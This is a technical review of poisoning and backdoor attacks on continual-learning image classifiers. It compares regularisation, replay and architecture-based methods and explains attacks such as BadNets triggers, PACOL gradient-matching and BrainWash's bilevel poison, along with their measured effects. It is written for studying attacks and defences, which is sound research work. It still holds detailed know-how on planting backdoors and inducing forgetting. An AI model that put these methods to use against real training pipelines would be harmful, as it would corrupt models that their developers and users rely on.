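# Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks on Replay-Based and Architecture-Based Continual Learning

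## Continual learning, poisoning and backdoors

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. For example, a model that reads medical scans might learn one group of diseases this year and another next year, when its developers may have already deleted the first set of scans to protect privacy or save storage. Training a neural network on a new task tends to erase what it learned from the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and most continual learning methods are designed to prevent it.

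Learning in sequence also gives an attacker repeated chances to insert altered examples, and those in a single task can affect the tasks before and after it. The attacker may want the model to lose its earlier skills, or to misbehave only when an input contains a secret pattern. Early research on these attacks concentrated on methods that penalise changes to important weights. Replay-based methods instead train again on old data, and architecture-based methods set aside parts of the network for each task. Whether these two families have the same weaknesses depends on how each protects old knowledge and on what the attacker can access.

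### Forgetting in two tasks

Suppose a network first learns to tell cats from dogs (task A) and then cows from horses (task B). It stores what it learns in its weights, which are adjustable numbers written together as $\theta$. Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on task A ends with weights $\hat\theta_A$ that work for cats and dogs. Training on task B starts from $\hat\theta_A$, but the loss now comes only from cows and horses. It does not rise when the network begins to confuse cats with dogs, so training moves the weights that task A relied on to values that lower the loss on task B.

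Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain forgetting in this way. They add that a network does not forget when it trains on both tasks mixed together, because the weights can then settle on values that suit both. Continual learning assumes that the tasks cannot be mixed like this. How much a network forgets varies with the data. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. A small network that learned the tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting, averaged 85.41% accuracy at the end, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same procedure gave 69.53%.

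### What each family preserves

**Regularisation methods preserve weights.** The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. While the network trains on a new task, EWC minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\hat\theta_i$ is its value when training on the old task ended. $F_i$ is the weight's estimated importance to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, and a larger $F_i$ makes the spring stiffer.

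$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is computed by running old inputs through the old network, taking the derivative of the log-probability of each output label with respect to weight $i$, squaring it, and averaging over the inputs and over the labels in proportion to their predicted probability. A weight that barely affects the outputs has an $F_i$ near zero and can change freely. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead put the same penalty on every weight, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly. In van de Ven's five-task tests, EWC raised the final accuracy to 99.12% on the digits and 84.91% on the photographs. A related method, learning without forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights.

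**Replay methods preserve data.** They mix old examples into the training on each new task and minimise a joint loss. In the form used by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

where $N$ counts the tasks so far, including the current one. Both terms are ordinary classification losses, one on new examples and one on replayed examples. On the second task they count equally; by the fifth, the replayed examples carry four fifths of the weight. The weights may move anywhere, provided the replayed examples still come out right.

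The old examples can come from a memory buffer, a small store of originals. Van de Ven and colleagues kept 100 per class, chosen at random; some other methods use reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of a data stream. In generative replay, a second network learns to imitate the old data, and a saved copy of the old classifier labels the imitations. Other replay methods use the buffer to constrain training updates. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed GEM, which estimates whether an update would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task. If it would, GEM replaces the update with the nearest one that, by the same estimate, would not.

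**Architecture-based methods preserve parts of the network.** Some methods store a binary mask $m_t$ for each task $t$, and the network computes $f(x;\,m_t\odot\theta)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The loss can be the new task's loss alone, with no penalty or replay term, because the method protects earlier tasks by restricting which weights an update can change. Parameter isolation freezes the weights that belong to earlier tasks, as PackNet does after pruning the weights a task can spare. Dynamic expansion adds a new module for the new task and leaves the old ones unchanged.

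De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, note that fixing the weights of old tasks can guarantee maximal stability. However, a network of fixed size then runs out of free weights, and an expanding one keeps growing. Masking units without freezing weights protects old tasks less. Context-dependent gating (XdG), for example, switches off a random subset of units for each task. The active subsets can overlap, so training on a later task can still change weights that an earlier one uses.

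Researchers sometimes assign the same continual learning method to different families. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, count XdG as a regularisation method, while van de Ven and colleagues group it with methods that use separate components for each task. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, list LwF under replay, although it stores no old examples. Readers therefore need to check which method produced a result reported for "replay" or "regularisation".

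### Task-incremental and class-incremental learning

In task-incremental learning, the model receives each test input along with the identity of its task, so it can use a separate output layer, or head, for each task. For example, it may receive a photograph and the information that the choice is between cat and dog. In class-incremental learning, it receives only the photograph and must choose among cat, dog, cow and horse, even though cats and cows never appeared in the same round of training. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same but the kind of input changes.

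The choice of setting can reverse a verdict on a method. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the five-task digit test both ways, with these final accuracies:

| Method | Family | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 84.32% | 19.89% |
| EWC | Regularisation | 99.06% | 20.64% |
| Stored examples, 100 per class | Replay | 98.98% | 88.79% |
| Deep generative replay | Replay | 99.50% | 90.35% |
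| XdG | Architecture-based | 99.10% | Needs task label |
| Separate network per task | Architecture-based | 99.57% | Needs task label |
| All tasks trained together | Upper reference | 99.67% | 98.17% |

EWC's accuracy of near 20% in the class-incremental test is what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten digits, so EWC gave almost no protection against forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a penalty doesn't let the network compare classes that never appear together, whereas replay presents them together during training. The strong result for generative replay depends on simple images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, it reached only 9.67% in the class-incremental test, compared with 37.57% for stored examples.

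Architecture-based methods must use the right mask or module for each input. Without a task label, they need a routing step that infers the task from the input, and an attacker could attack that step. The setting also limits which labels an attacker can force the model to output. With a separate head for each task, a cat photograph can be misclassified as "dog" if the two classes share a task, but not as "horse" if that class belongs to another task. A shared classifier allows any label.

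### Poisoning, backdoors and test-time attacks

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, and some changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. Induced forgetting resembles the first kind, but the damage is to earlier tasks whose data the attacker may never have tampered with. NIST notes that broad damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. In continual learning, this is true only if the developer still has test data for the earlier tasks and uses it.

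A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a learned association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger, but leaves its other outputs largely unchanged. Triggers can be fixed patterns, patterns that vary between inputs, physical objects in front of a camera, or words in a text. Guo and colleagues reserve the term "data poisoning" for attacks that aim to degrade the whole model. NIST uses the term more broadly and treats backdoors as one possible result of poisoning.

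Adversarial examples are a separate matter. These are inputs that an attacker alters slightly after training so that an unmodified model gets them wrong. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest ways to make them, computes

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $J$ is the loss for the label the attacker wants, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The gradient is with respect to the input, so the weights stay as they are. Khan and colleagues applied this and two stronger attacks to continual learners and found that they could push images of any class, from old or current tasks, into a class of their choosing. Their finding concerns test-time robustness and leaves open whether those learners resist poisoning. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages: the attacker plants the association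 during training and later presents the trigger. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

The simplest backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They copied a random share of the MNIST training images, brightened one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the label, and added the copies to the training set. Then they retrained an ordinary digit classifier. That corner is always dark in the original images, so the bright patch always appeared with the false label.

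Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. When the trigger was designed to shift every digit to the next one up, the network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images as intended. A developer who tested only on clean images would have seen nothing wrong. The attack also worked on street signs. A backdoored detector classified about 90% of stop signs as speed limits when they were marked with a yellow square the size of a sticky note.

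These figures are for an unusually powerful attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim outsources all of training, and in some runs they had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge. An attacker who can only add images to one task in a sequence cannot change these settings or prevent later tasks from changing the weights that respond to the trigger.

### What the attacker controls

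Attacks on continual learning assume quite different kinds of access, which an attacker may also combine:

| Access | What it permits |
|---|---|
| One task's data | Inserting or altering examples while the model trains on that task |
| Labels | Attaching false labels to examples, as in BadNets |
| The memory buffer | Planting examples that the model may train on again with every later task |
| The training code | Changing how the program computes the loss, or creating poisoned examples as it runs |
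| Released weights | Supplying a model that already contains a backdoor before the victim starts training |

In a clean-label attack, the adversary can alter training data, such as an image, but does not control its label. This happens, for instance, when antivirus software labels files that attackers have submitted. Guo and colleagues study two attackers with different kinds of access. One never sees the training data and works entirely through tampered loss code. The other controls training on a single task, while the other tasks are trained without interference. Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know about the model, with some requiring its weights and others only its outputs.

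### Measuring forgetting and backdoors

Two numbers recur in the experiments. Backward transfer (BWT) measures forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task after each round of training and write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. For $T$ tasks,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative BWT means forgetting, and a positive one means that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on continual learning for malicious code, builds the same matrix and reports the size of any negative BWT as forgetting.

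Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that a backdoored model classifies as the attacker's target label. The test should exclude inputs whose true label is that label.

Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs, then cows from horses, then sheep from goats, with a separate head for each task. An attacker poisons the first task so that the model labels a cat image "dog" when it has a small patch in the corner. The invented figures below compare this model with one trained on clean data. Both models have the same accuracy on ordinary images, and the test uses 500 cat images with the patch added.

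| Tested after | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy | Task 3 accuracy | Patched cats called "dog", clean model | Patched cats called "dog", backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98% | – | – | 10 | 480 |
| Task 2 | 90% | 96% | – | 50 | 350 |
| Task 3 | 80% | 91% | 95% | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 98% to 80% on task 1 and from 96% to 91% on task 2, so BWT, the average change, is (−18 − 5) / 2 = −11.5 percentage points. This is ordinary forgetting, with no attack on accuracy. If a different attacker poisoned task 3 and the last row were 62%, 79% and 95%, BWT would be (−36 − 17) / 2 = −26.5 points. The attack would account for 15 of those points, which can't be calculated without the clean run.

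BWT can also make a poor model look good. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests on rotated digits, a separate small predictor for each task scored a BWT of zero with an average accuracy of only 56%. Training on later tasks did not change the earlier predictors, so they could not forget, however poorly they had learned their own tasks. In class-incremental learning, BWT also depends on which labels the model may choose from. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) computes BWT with only the task's own labels available, and adds a forgetting score, which measures the drop in accuracy when the model may choose any label seen so far. The forgetting score is closer to the real problem, but it also rises simply because there are more classes to confuse.

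The ASR of the backdoored model is 480/500, or 96%, after the first task, then 70%, then 40%. The clean model, which never saw the patch in training, classifies 2%, then 10%, then 20% of the same pictures as "dog". It is forgetting the difference between cats and dogs, and with only two labels in the head, every misclassified cat is labelled "dog". Subtracting this baseline leaves 94, 60 and 20 points for the backdoor, so the final ASR of 40% overstates the backdoor's effect. Even without a backdoor, a model that had completely forgotten the first task and guessed at random would have an ASR of about 50%.

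The same correction matters in real data. Gu and colleagues took a detector with a backdoor for US traffic signs and retrained part of it on clean Swedish ones. It then misclassified 38.4% of Swedish signs carrying the trigger, compared with 29.8% for a detector that had never been backdoored, so the surviving backdoor accounts for 8.6 percentage points of the error.

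## The weaknesses found in regularisation methods and what sharing them would mean

Poisoning can do three kinds of damage to a model that learns tasks in sequence. It can erase old skills, plant an association that survives later training, or stop the model from learning what comes next. Researchers have used "forgetting" for more than one of these, although the three require different tests. In the table below, the attacker poisons task $p$ out of $T$ tasks, and $R_{i,j}$ is again the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$.

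| Weakness | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Induced forgetting | Accuracy falls on a task $i$ that came before $p$ | $R^{\text{clean}}_{T,i}-R^{\text{poisoned}}_{T,i}$ |
| Lasting retention | A backdoor from task $p$ still works after later, clean tasks | Final ASR, minus that of a clean model |
| Blocked learning | The model learns a clean task $j$ that comes after $p$ less well | $R^{\text{clean}}_{j,j}-R^{\text{poisoned}}_{j,j}$ |

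Backward transfer (BWT) can hide blocked learning, because a model that never learned a task well has little to forget. If a clean model's accuracy on a task drops from 90% to 80% and a poisoned model's drops from 60% to 58%, the poisoned model has the better BWT.

### Induced forgetting

EWC's penalty only roughly approximates the loss on the old task, because it ignores how weights act together.

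In an invented case with two weights, moving them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the old task's loss by $\frac{1}{2}(d_1^2+d_2^2+1.8\,d_1d_2)$. With both importances and $\lambda$ equal to 1, EWC adds a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(d_1^2+d_2^2)$. The penalty is 1 whether both weights increase by 1 or one increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1, but the old loss rises by 1.9 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. An attacker who can steer training towards the first move therefore raises the old loss 19 times as much as the second move would, at the same penalty.

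The developer, like the training procedure, may not have access to the old data. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, point out that the developer can then judge the model before release only by its accuracy on the new task, which a well-made attack leaves intact.

The attack trained a small network to generate noise for the new task's images. It repeatedly trained a temporary copy of the victim model on the noisy images, using the victim's own penalty, and then adjusted the noise to raise the loss on one chosen old task. A further term discouraged changes in the model's outputs on the other old tasks. This attacker is strong, with access to the current model and the training data of every task.

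The victim models learned five tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled in a different way. EWC ended with 90.3% accuracy on the first task after clean training, 86.6% when the last task contained random noise, and 60.1% under the attack. Its accuracy on each of the other four tasks stayed above 93%. A network with no protection against forgetting kept 80.6% on clean data, so the attack more than cancelled EWC's benefit. A second test, on pairs of digits, provides little evidence about the attack because EWC scored only 43.2% on the first pair before any attack.

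Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, explain the damage through gradients. The crudest way to erase an old task is to take some of its images, give them wrong labels and slip them into the new task's data. Mislabelled images from another task are fairly easy to spot, however. PACOL instead makes small changes to images from the new task, and leaves their labels correct, until

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{\text{new}}+\delta;\theta),\,y_{\text{new}}\big)\approx\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{\text{old}};\theta),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

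An example affects the weights only through its gradient, so the disguised images push the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled ones. The idea builds on a clean-label attack that Li and Ditzler tried on three continual learning algorithms in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022).

Disguising the poisoned images removes most of the attack's effect. On five tasks of rotated digits, with 5% poison in the last two, mislabelled images cut EWC's accuracy on the first task from 63.2% to 33.0%. Disguised images cut it to 55.7% when the attacker had the model's weights, and to 59.6% when the attacker did not know even the model's architecture. The margins of error for 59.6% and the clean 63.2% overlap. Disguised images did more damage to synaptic intelligence (SI), a relative of EWC that estimates importance during training, cutting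 its accuracy from 54.5% to 42.4% and 47.0% in the same two conditions.

### BrainWash step by step

These attackers all needed data from the task they wanted to erase. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. Its attacker has the victim's current weights and the data for the next task, but no data from earlier tasks, and doesn't know which continual learning method the victim uses.

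The attacker first reconstructs approximate old data from the model, using the size of each task's head to work out how many classes the task had. For a chosen class, the attacker adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to that class. Many meaningless images would pass this test, so the attacker also favours smooth images and images whose internal activations match the averages and variances stored in the network during training. In a test on EWC, the finished attack worked about as well with these reconstructions as with real old images, causing 28.8 and 28.2 points of forgetting respectively, compared with 5.2 after clean training.

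Next comes an optimisation on two levels. Let $\hat D_t$ be the reconstructed data for old task $t$, $D_T$ the new task's data, and $\delta$ the noise added to it. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathcal{L}\big(\hat D_t;\,\tilde\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \tilde\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D_T+\delta;\,\theta)$$

and no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The inner problem, on the right, predicts the weights that the victim will have after training on the noisy images. The outer problem chooses the noise that makes those weights as bad as possible for the old tasks. Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's method, the inner problem uses ordinary training with no penalty.

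Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run. Abbasi and colleagues therefore replace the run with a single step from the current weights $\theta^*$, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\tilde\theta(\delta)\approx\theta^*-\alpha\,g(\delta),\qquad g(\delta)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_T+\delta;\,\theta^*)$$

For a small step, the loss on the old tasks changes by about $-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)\cdot g(\delta)$. The loss rises fastest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that learning the new images makes the model forget the old ones. PACOL produces the same conflict by imitating mislabelled old data.

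Abbasi and colleagues consider two attackers. The "reckless" one aims only to cause forgetting. The "cautious" one expects the victim to check accuracy on the new task, so it subtracts a multiple of the loss on clean new images from the outer objective. The table gives their BWT results, in percentage points, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and task identity given at test time. The five methods, EWC, AFEC, ANCL, memory aware synapses (MAS) and Riemannian walk (RWALK), all penalise changes to important weights.

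| Method | Clean | Uniform noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |
| MAS | −1.8 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |

The uniform-noise column shows that noise this strong causes forgetting even when it isn't designed to. For EWC, it accounts for 7.0 of the 23.9 points that the reckless attack adds to clean forgetting. For RWALK, uniform noise did more harm than the reckless attack. The cautious attack also beat the reckless one on MAS and RWALK, which shouldn't happen if the optimisation worked perfectly, since the reckless attacker has fewer constraints. Evidently, one step of ordinary training poorly predicts how these two methods learn.

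The evidence is clearer at the smaller noise bound, $\varepsilon=0.1$. Uniform noise left BWT within one point of the clean value for all five methods, while the reckless attack lowered it by a further 4.2 to 9.4 points. These are single figures without error bars, but the attack lowered BWT more than noise did for every method.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the damage at the larger bound comes from training on a badly corrupted task. Three poisoning methods not designed for continual learning gave EWC a BWT between −19.4 and −22.9. A developer with clean test images for the new task could also easily notice the attack at that strength, because even the cautious version cut accuracy on that task from 68.3% to 42.2% for EWC and by 11.9 to 27.7 points for the other four methods. The reckless version cut EWC's accuracy to 25.5%. Raising EWC's penalty weakened the attack slightly but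 considerably reduced normal performance. Abbasi and colleagues also report more forgetting in two replay methods.

### Lasting retention

Backdoor research on continual learning started from a different suspicion, that a method good at keeping knowledge would also keep what an attacker had taught it. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) tested EWC on five tasks of scrambled digits. They put a small grey square in the corner of 1% of the training images, labelled those "0", and left the first task's training data clean. Then they added the square to half of the first task's test images.

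| Tasks poisoned | First task, no trigger | First task, trigger on half the images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | – |
| Tasks 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 68.6% |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| Task 5 only | 98.1% | 91.4% |

The model still classified ordinary images from the first task as well as before and failed only on those with the square, so it had not forgotten the task, although the paper's title suggests it had. If the marked and unmarked halves were otherwise alike, it misclassified about 61% of the marked images when the attacker had poisoned four tasks and about 15% when only one was poisoned.

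Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, obtained a much stronger effect with a frame too faint for people to see. They again poisoned 1% of every task after the first, this time using rotated digits. With the frame on every test image except the zeros, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–88% to about 10% for EWC and an online variant, and to 11% for SI. A model that labelled every marked digit "0" would score about 10%.

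These results establish that a backdoor learned in one task can work on images from another, but not that it lasts, because in every scenario of both studies the attacker poisons the final task and no clean training follows. The argument that EWC would protect the trigger is also incomplete, because EWC averages each weight's importance over the task's inputs. If only 1% of them carry the trigger, a weight that matters to those inputs alone gets about a hundredth of the importance it would have if all of them did. EWC's penalty for changing that weight may then be too weak to preserve the backdoor. Guo and colleagues' attack on a single task, the Latent Task Backdoor, was built to survive the clean tasks that follow.

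### Blocked learning of later tasks

The evidence for blocked learning is newer and more mixed. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, July 2025) studies an attacker who has one task's data and no access to the model. In the paper's "bait" attack, the attacker applies an image corruption such as blur to half of the task's classes and leaves the labels correct. The model can then tell the classes apart partly by the blur, so it needs to learn less about what the objects look like.

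They ran the attack on EWC and on LwF, which penalises changes in outputs, both in class-incremental learning. The figures are final accuracies on the tasks after the poisoned one.

| Method | Data | Clean | Bait attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| LwF | CIFAR-100 | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| EWC | CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| EWC | CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 56.8% |

LwF also lost 18.5 points on the CIFAR-10 tasks that came before the poisoned one. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all the CIFAR-10 tasks together, the same poison left accuracy on the clean classes almost unchanged, so the spread of damage to other tasks depends on learning in sequence. However, final accuracy doesn't show whether a model scored badly on a later task because it never learned the task properly or because it forgot the task afterwards.

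EWC's apparent immunity should also be treated with caution, at least on CIFAR-10, where it had very little accuracy to lose. It is also unclear whether the penalty causes the blocking. If it did so by holding bad features in place, a stronger penalty should cause more blocking. But when Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold, the relative loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4, while the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. The model with the stronger penalty may have learned less from the poisoned data in the first place.

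Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, made blocked learning the main goal of an attack. Their paper, from August 2026, reports 4,480 simulations, although the breakdown by attack adds up to 4,500. Half of the runs are clean comparisons. None of them uses a regularisation method. Two of the three algorithms, iCaRL and ER-ACE, belong to the replay family. The third, DER, is architecture-based: the letters stand for Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. (A replay method called Dark Experience Replay has the same abbreviation.)

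Two of the six attacks swap labels or images wholesale, and the other four use the model's gradients to make small changes to images. The "coincident" attacks poison the task they are meant to spoil, and the "preceding" attacks poison the task before it. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with one class per task.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Effect on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives an earlier task's images the label of the victim task | Lower accuracy in all three algorithms, by up to 40% in DER |
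| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Puts the victim task's images under an earlier task's label | Little or no loss in DER, some loss in the replay methods |
| Attraction-Coincident | Moves the victim's images towards an earlier class | Accuracy near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Moves the victim's images away from an earlier class | Accuracy near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | Moves the previous task's images towards the victim class | No change in DER, gains in five of eight iCaRL cases |
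| Repulsion-Preceding | Moves the previous task's images away from the victim class | Mixed, with losses of up to about 10% and some gains |

The most dramatic results provide the least evidence about blocked learning. In the coincident attacks, the model fails to learn a task whose own data the attacker has altered, which is ordinary poisoning. The preceding attacks leave the victim task clean, and their effects are small and inconsistent. The two exchange attacks, which replace every image or every label in a task, can be powerful. On MNIST, each cut iCaRL's accuracy on a later digit by 60% or more in the worst case. But a model that has learned handwritten 2s under the label "9" has contradictory data, and could struggle with real nines even if it saw all the tasks together. Kluss and Bunzel compare poisoned sequences with clean ones, which does not separate that problem from one specific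 to continual learning.

### How much poison a penalty can absorb

All of these experiments use short task sequences. Hu and Duan (2026) study what happens as the number of tasks $T$ grows in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their learner minimises each new task's loss plus a quadratic penalty for moving away from its previous weights, and can use a different penalty for each task. The attacker poisons $K$ tasks, with a budget $M$ that limits the average squared size of the change to each one. The poison may push in a consistent direction ("shifted") or average out to zero.

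Their main negative result is that no choice of penalty can guarantee convergence to the right weights if the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of all tasks with shifted data. The proof needs only one weight. Suppose every task supplies a noisy measurement of the same true value $w^*$. After task $t$ the error is

$$w_t-w^*=c_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*)+(1-c_t)(\text{noise}_t+\eta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the poison and $c_t$, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. Let the attacker add the same amount $\Delta$ every time. If the product of all the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the learner's starting error disappears, but its average error settles at $\Delta$. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the starting error remains even when nobody attacks. A penalty stiff enough to ignore the poison is too stiff to learn. Since this is true for any non-zero $\Delta$, a small budget does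 not save the learner.

Poison that averages out to zero is less dangerous because the learner can average over tasks. At best, the learner can reduce the poison's contribution to the squared error to about $M/T$ after $T$ poisoned tasks, where $M$ is the poison budget. This contribution vanishes if the budget grows more slowly than the number of tasks, but not if it grows in proportion. For the slower-growing budget, Hu and Duan derive a penalty that limits the weights' sensitivity to poison and speeds up convergence.

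The defender also does better if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, even with an unlimited budget. Hu and Duan add a detector that compares the two most recent weight updates and discards both if they look abnormal. For linear regression with poisoned labels, they prove that the expected squared error is then at most of order $K^2/T$ for a fixed rate of false alarms, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the total must therefore quadruple to keep the same bound. The guarantee requires both the penalty and the detector, so it does not cover plain EWC.

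This bound also isn't comparable with the BrainWash results, because every task in the linear model has the same true weights, so each clean task helps to repair the damage from a poisoned one. When the tasks differ, learning to recognise cows and horses does not restore the model's ability to recognise cats and dogs. The theorems concern overall error and do not cover backdoors.

Hu and Duan analyse only regularisation methods and leave replay to future work, but their experiments include the replay method iCaRL. Its ranking depended on the attack. When they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks with shifted data, iCaRL did better than EWC, and they attribute this to the clean old examples in its training. When poisoning was frequent but averaged out to zero, iCaRL did markedly worse than the regularisation methods.

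### What it means to share a weakness

Umer and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by asking whether "similar weaknesses" exist in data-based and architecture-based methods. The answer depends on which of three standards of similarity one applies.

**The same harm occurs.** This is the weakest claim. A replay or architecture-based method shares induced forgetting in this sense if some poison in a later task lowers its accuracy on earlier tasks by more than clean training and random noise do, even if the attacker uses a completely different technique. Developers would then need to test for the harm, but a defence designed for EWC might not help.

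In a stronger sense, methods share a weakness only if the same mechanism causes the harm in each. BrainWash succeeds against EWC because the new task's gradient can oppose the old tasks' gradient, and nothing in the training loss measures accuracy on the old tasks. Replay puts old examples back into the loss, and parameter isolation stops updates to the old weights. If either method still forgets under attack, the cause must be different, such as a buffer too small to represent the old task or a routing step that picks the wrong module. To test for a shared mechanism, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause and see whether the harm changes with it.

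**The same unmodified attack works.** In this case, poison made for a regularisation method also damages a method from another family, unchanged. BrainWash is suited to testing this because its attacker never uses the victim's penalty. Umer and Polikar's backdoor doesn't support the claim, because they changed the attack when they moved from EWC to generative replay. They added the trigger to images from the first task and inserted these into the later tasks, to counter the clean imitations that the generator kept supplying. Their results on generative replay can therefore show the same harm, but not that the same attack works.

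Either of the two stronger claims implies the first, but neither implies the other. Heavy random noise can harm two methods for unrelated reasons, and two methods can fail for the same reason even if each requires its own poison. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker whose attack transfers unmodified does not need to find out which method the victim uses, while a shared mechanism gives the defender reason to expect that one remedy could work for both.

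## Stored-example replay when a new task is poisoned

Replay is most likely to resist poisoning when the attacker can alter only the incoming task. The memory buffer then holds clean old examples with correct labels, and the model trains on them alongside the poisoned ones. *PACOL* describes the intuition as a correct memory working against the attacker's false memory. The replayed examples add a measure of old-task accuracy to the training loss, which EWC lacks.

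### Why clean old examples should help

Suppose replayed examples carry a share $\beta$ of the total loss. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient on the poisoned new examples, $g_{\text{buf}}$ the gradient on the replayed ones, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on all the old data, most of which the developer no longer has. One training step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss on the old data by about

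$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\approx-\alpha\big[(1-\beta)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\beta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{buf}}\big]$$

Poisoning like BrainWash's makes $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ negative, so the first term raises the old loss. If the buffer represents the old data well, $g_{\text{buf}}$ points in roughly the same direction as $g_{\text{old}}$, and the second term lowers that loss.

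Research on clean data supports this. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model of fine-tuning in which training only on new data drives the weight given to old data to zero. When old samples are mixed into the training data, the optimal weight is no longer zero. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay removed forgetting entirely, even though the model had generated the replayed data itself. A small buffer can be enough because learning something is usually harder than retaining it, according to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). However, a task designed to cause forgetting may take more replay to offset than an ordinary one.

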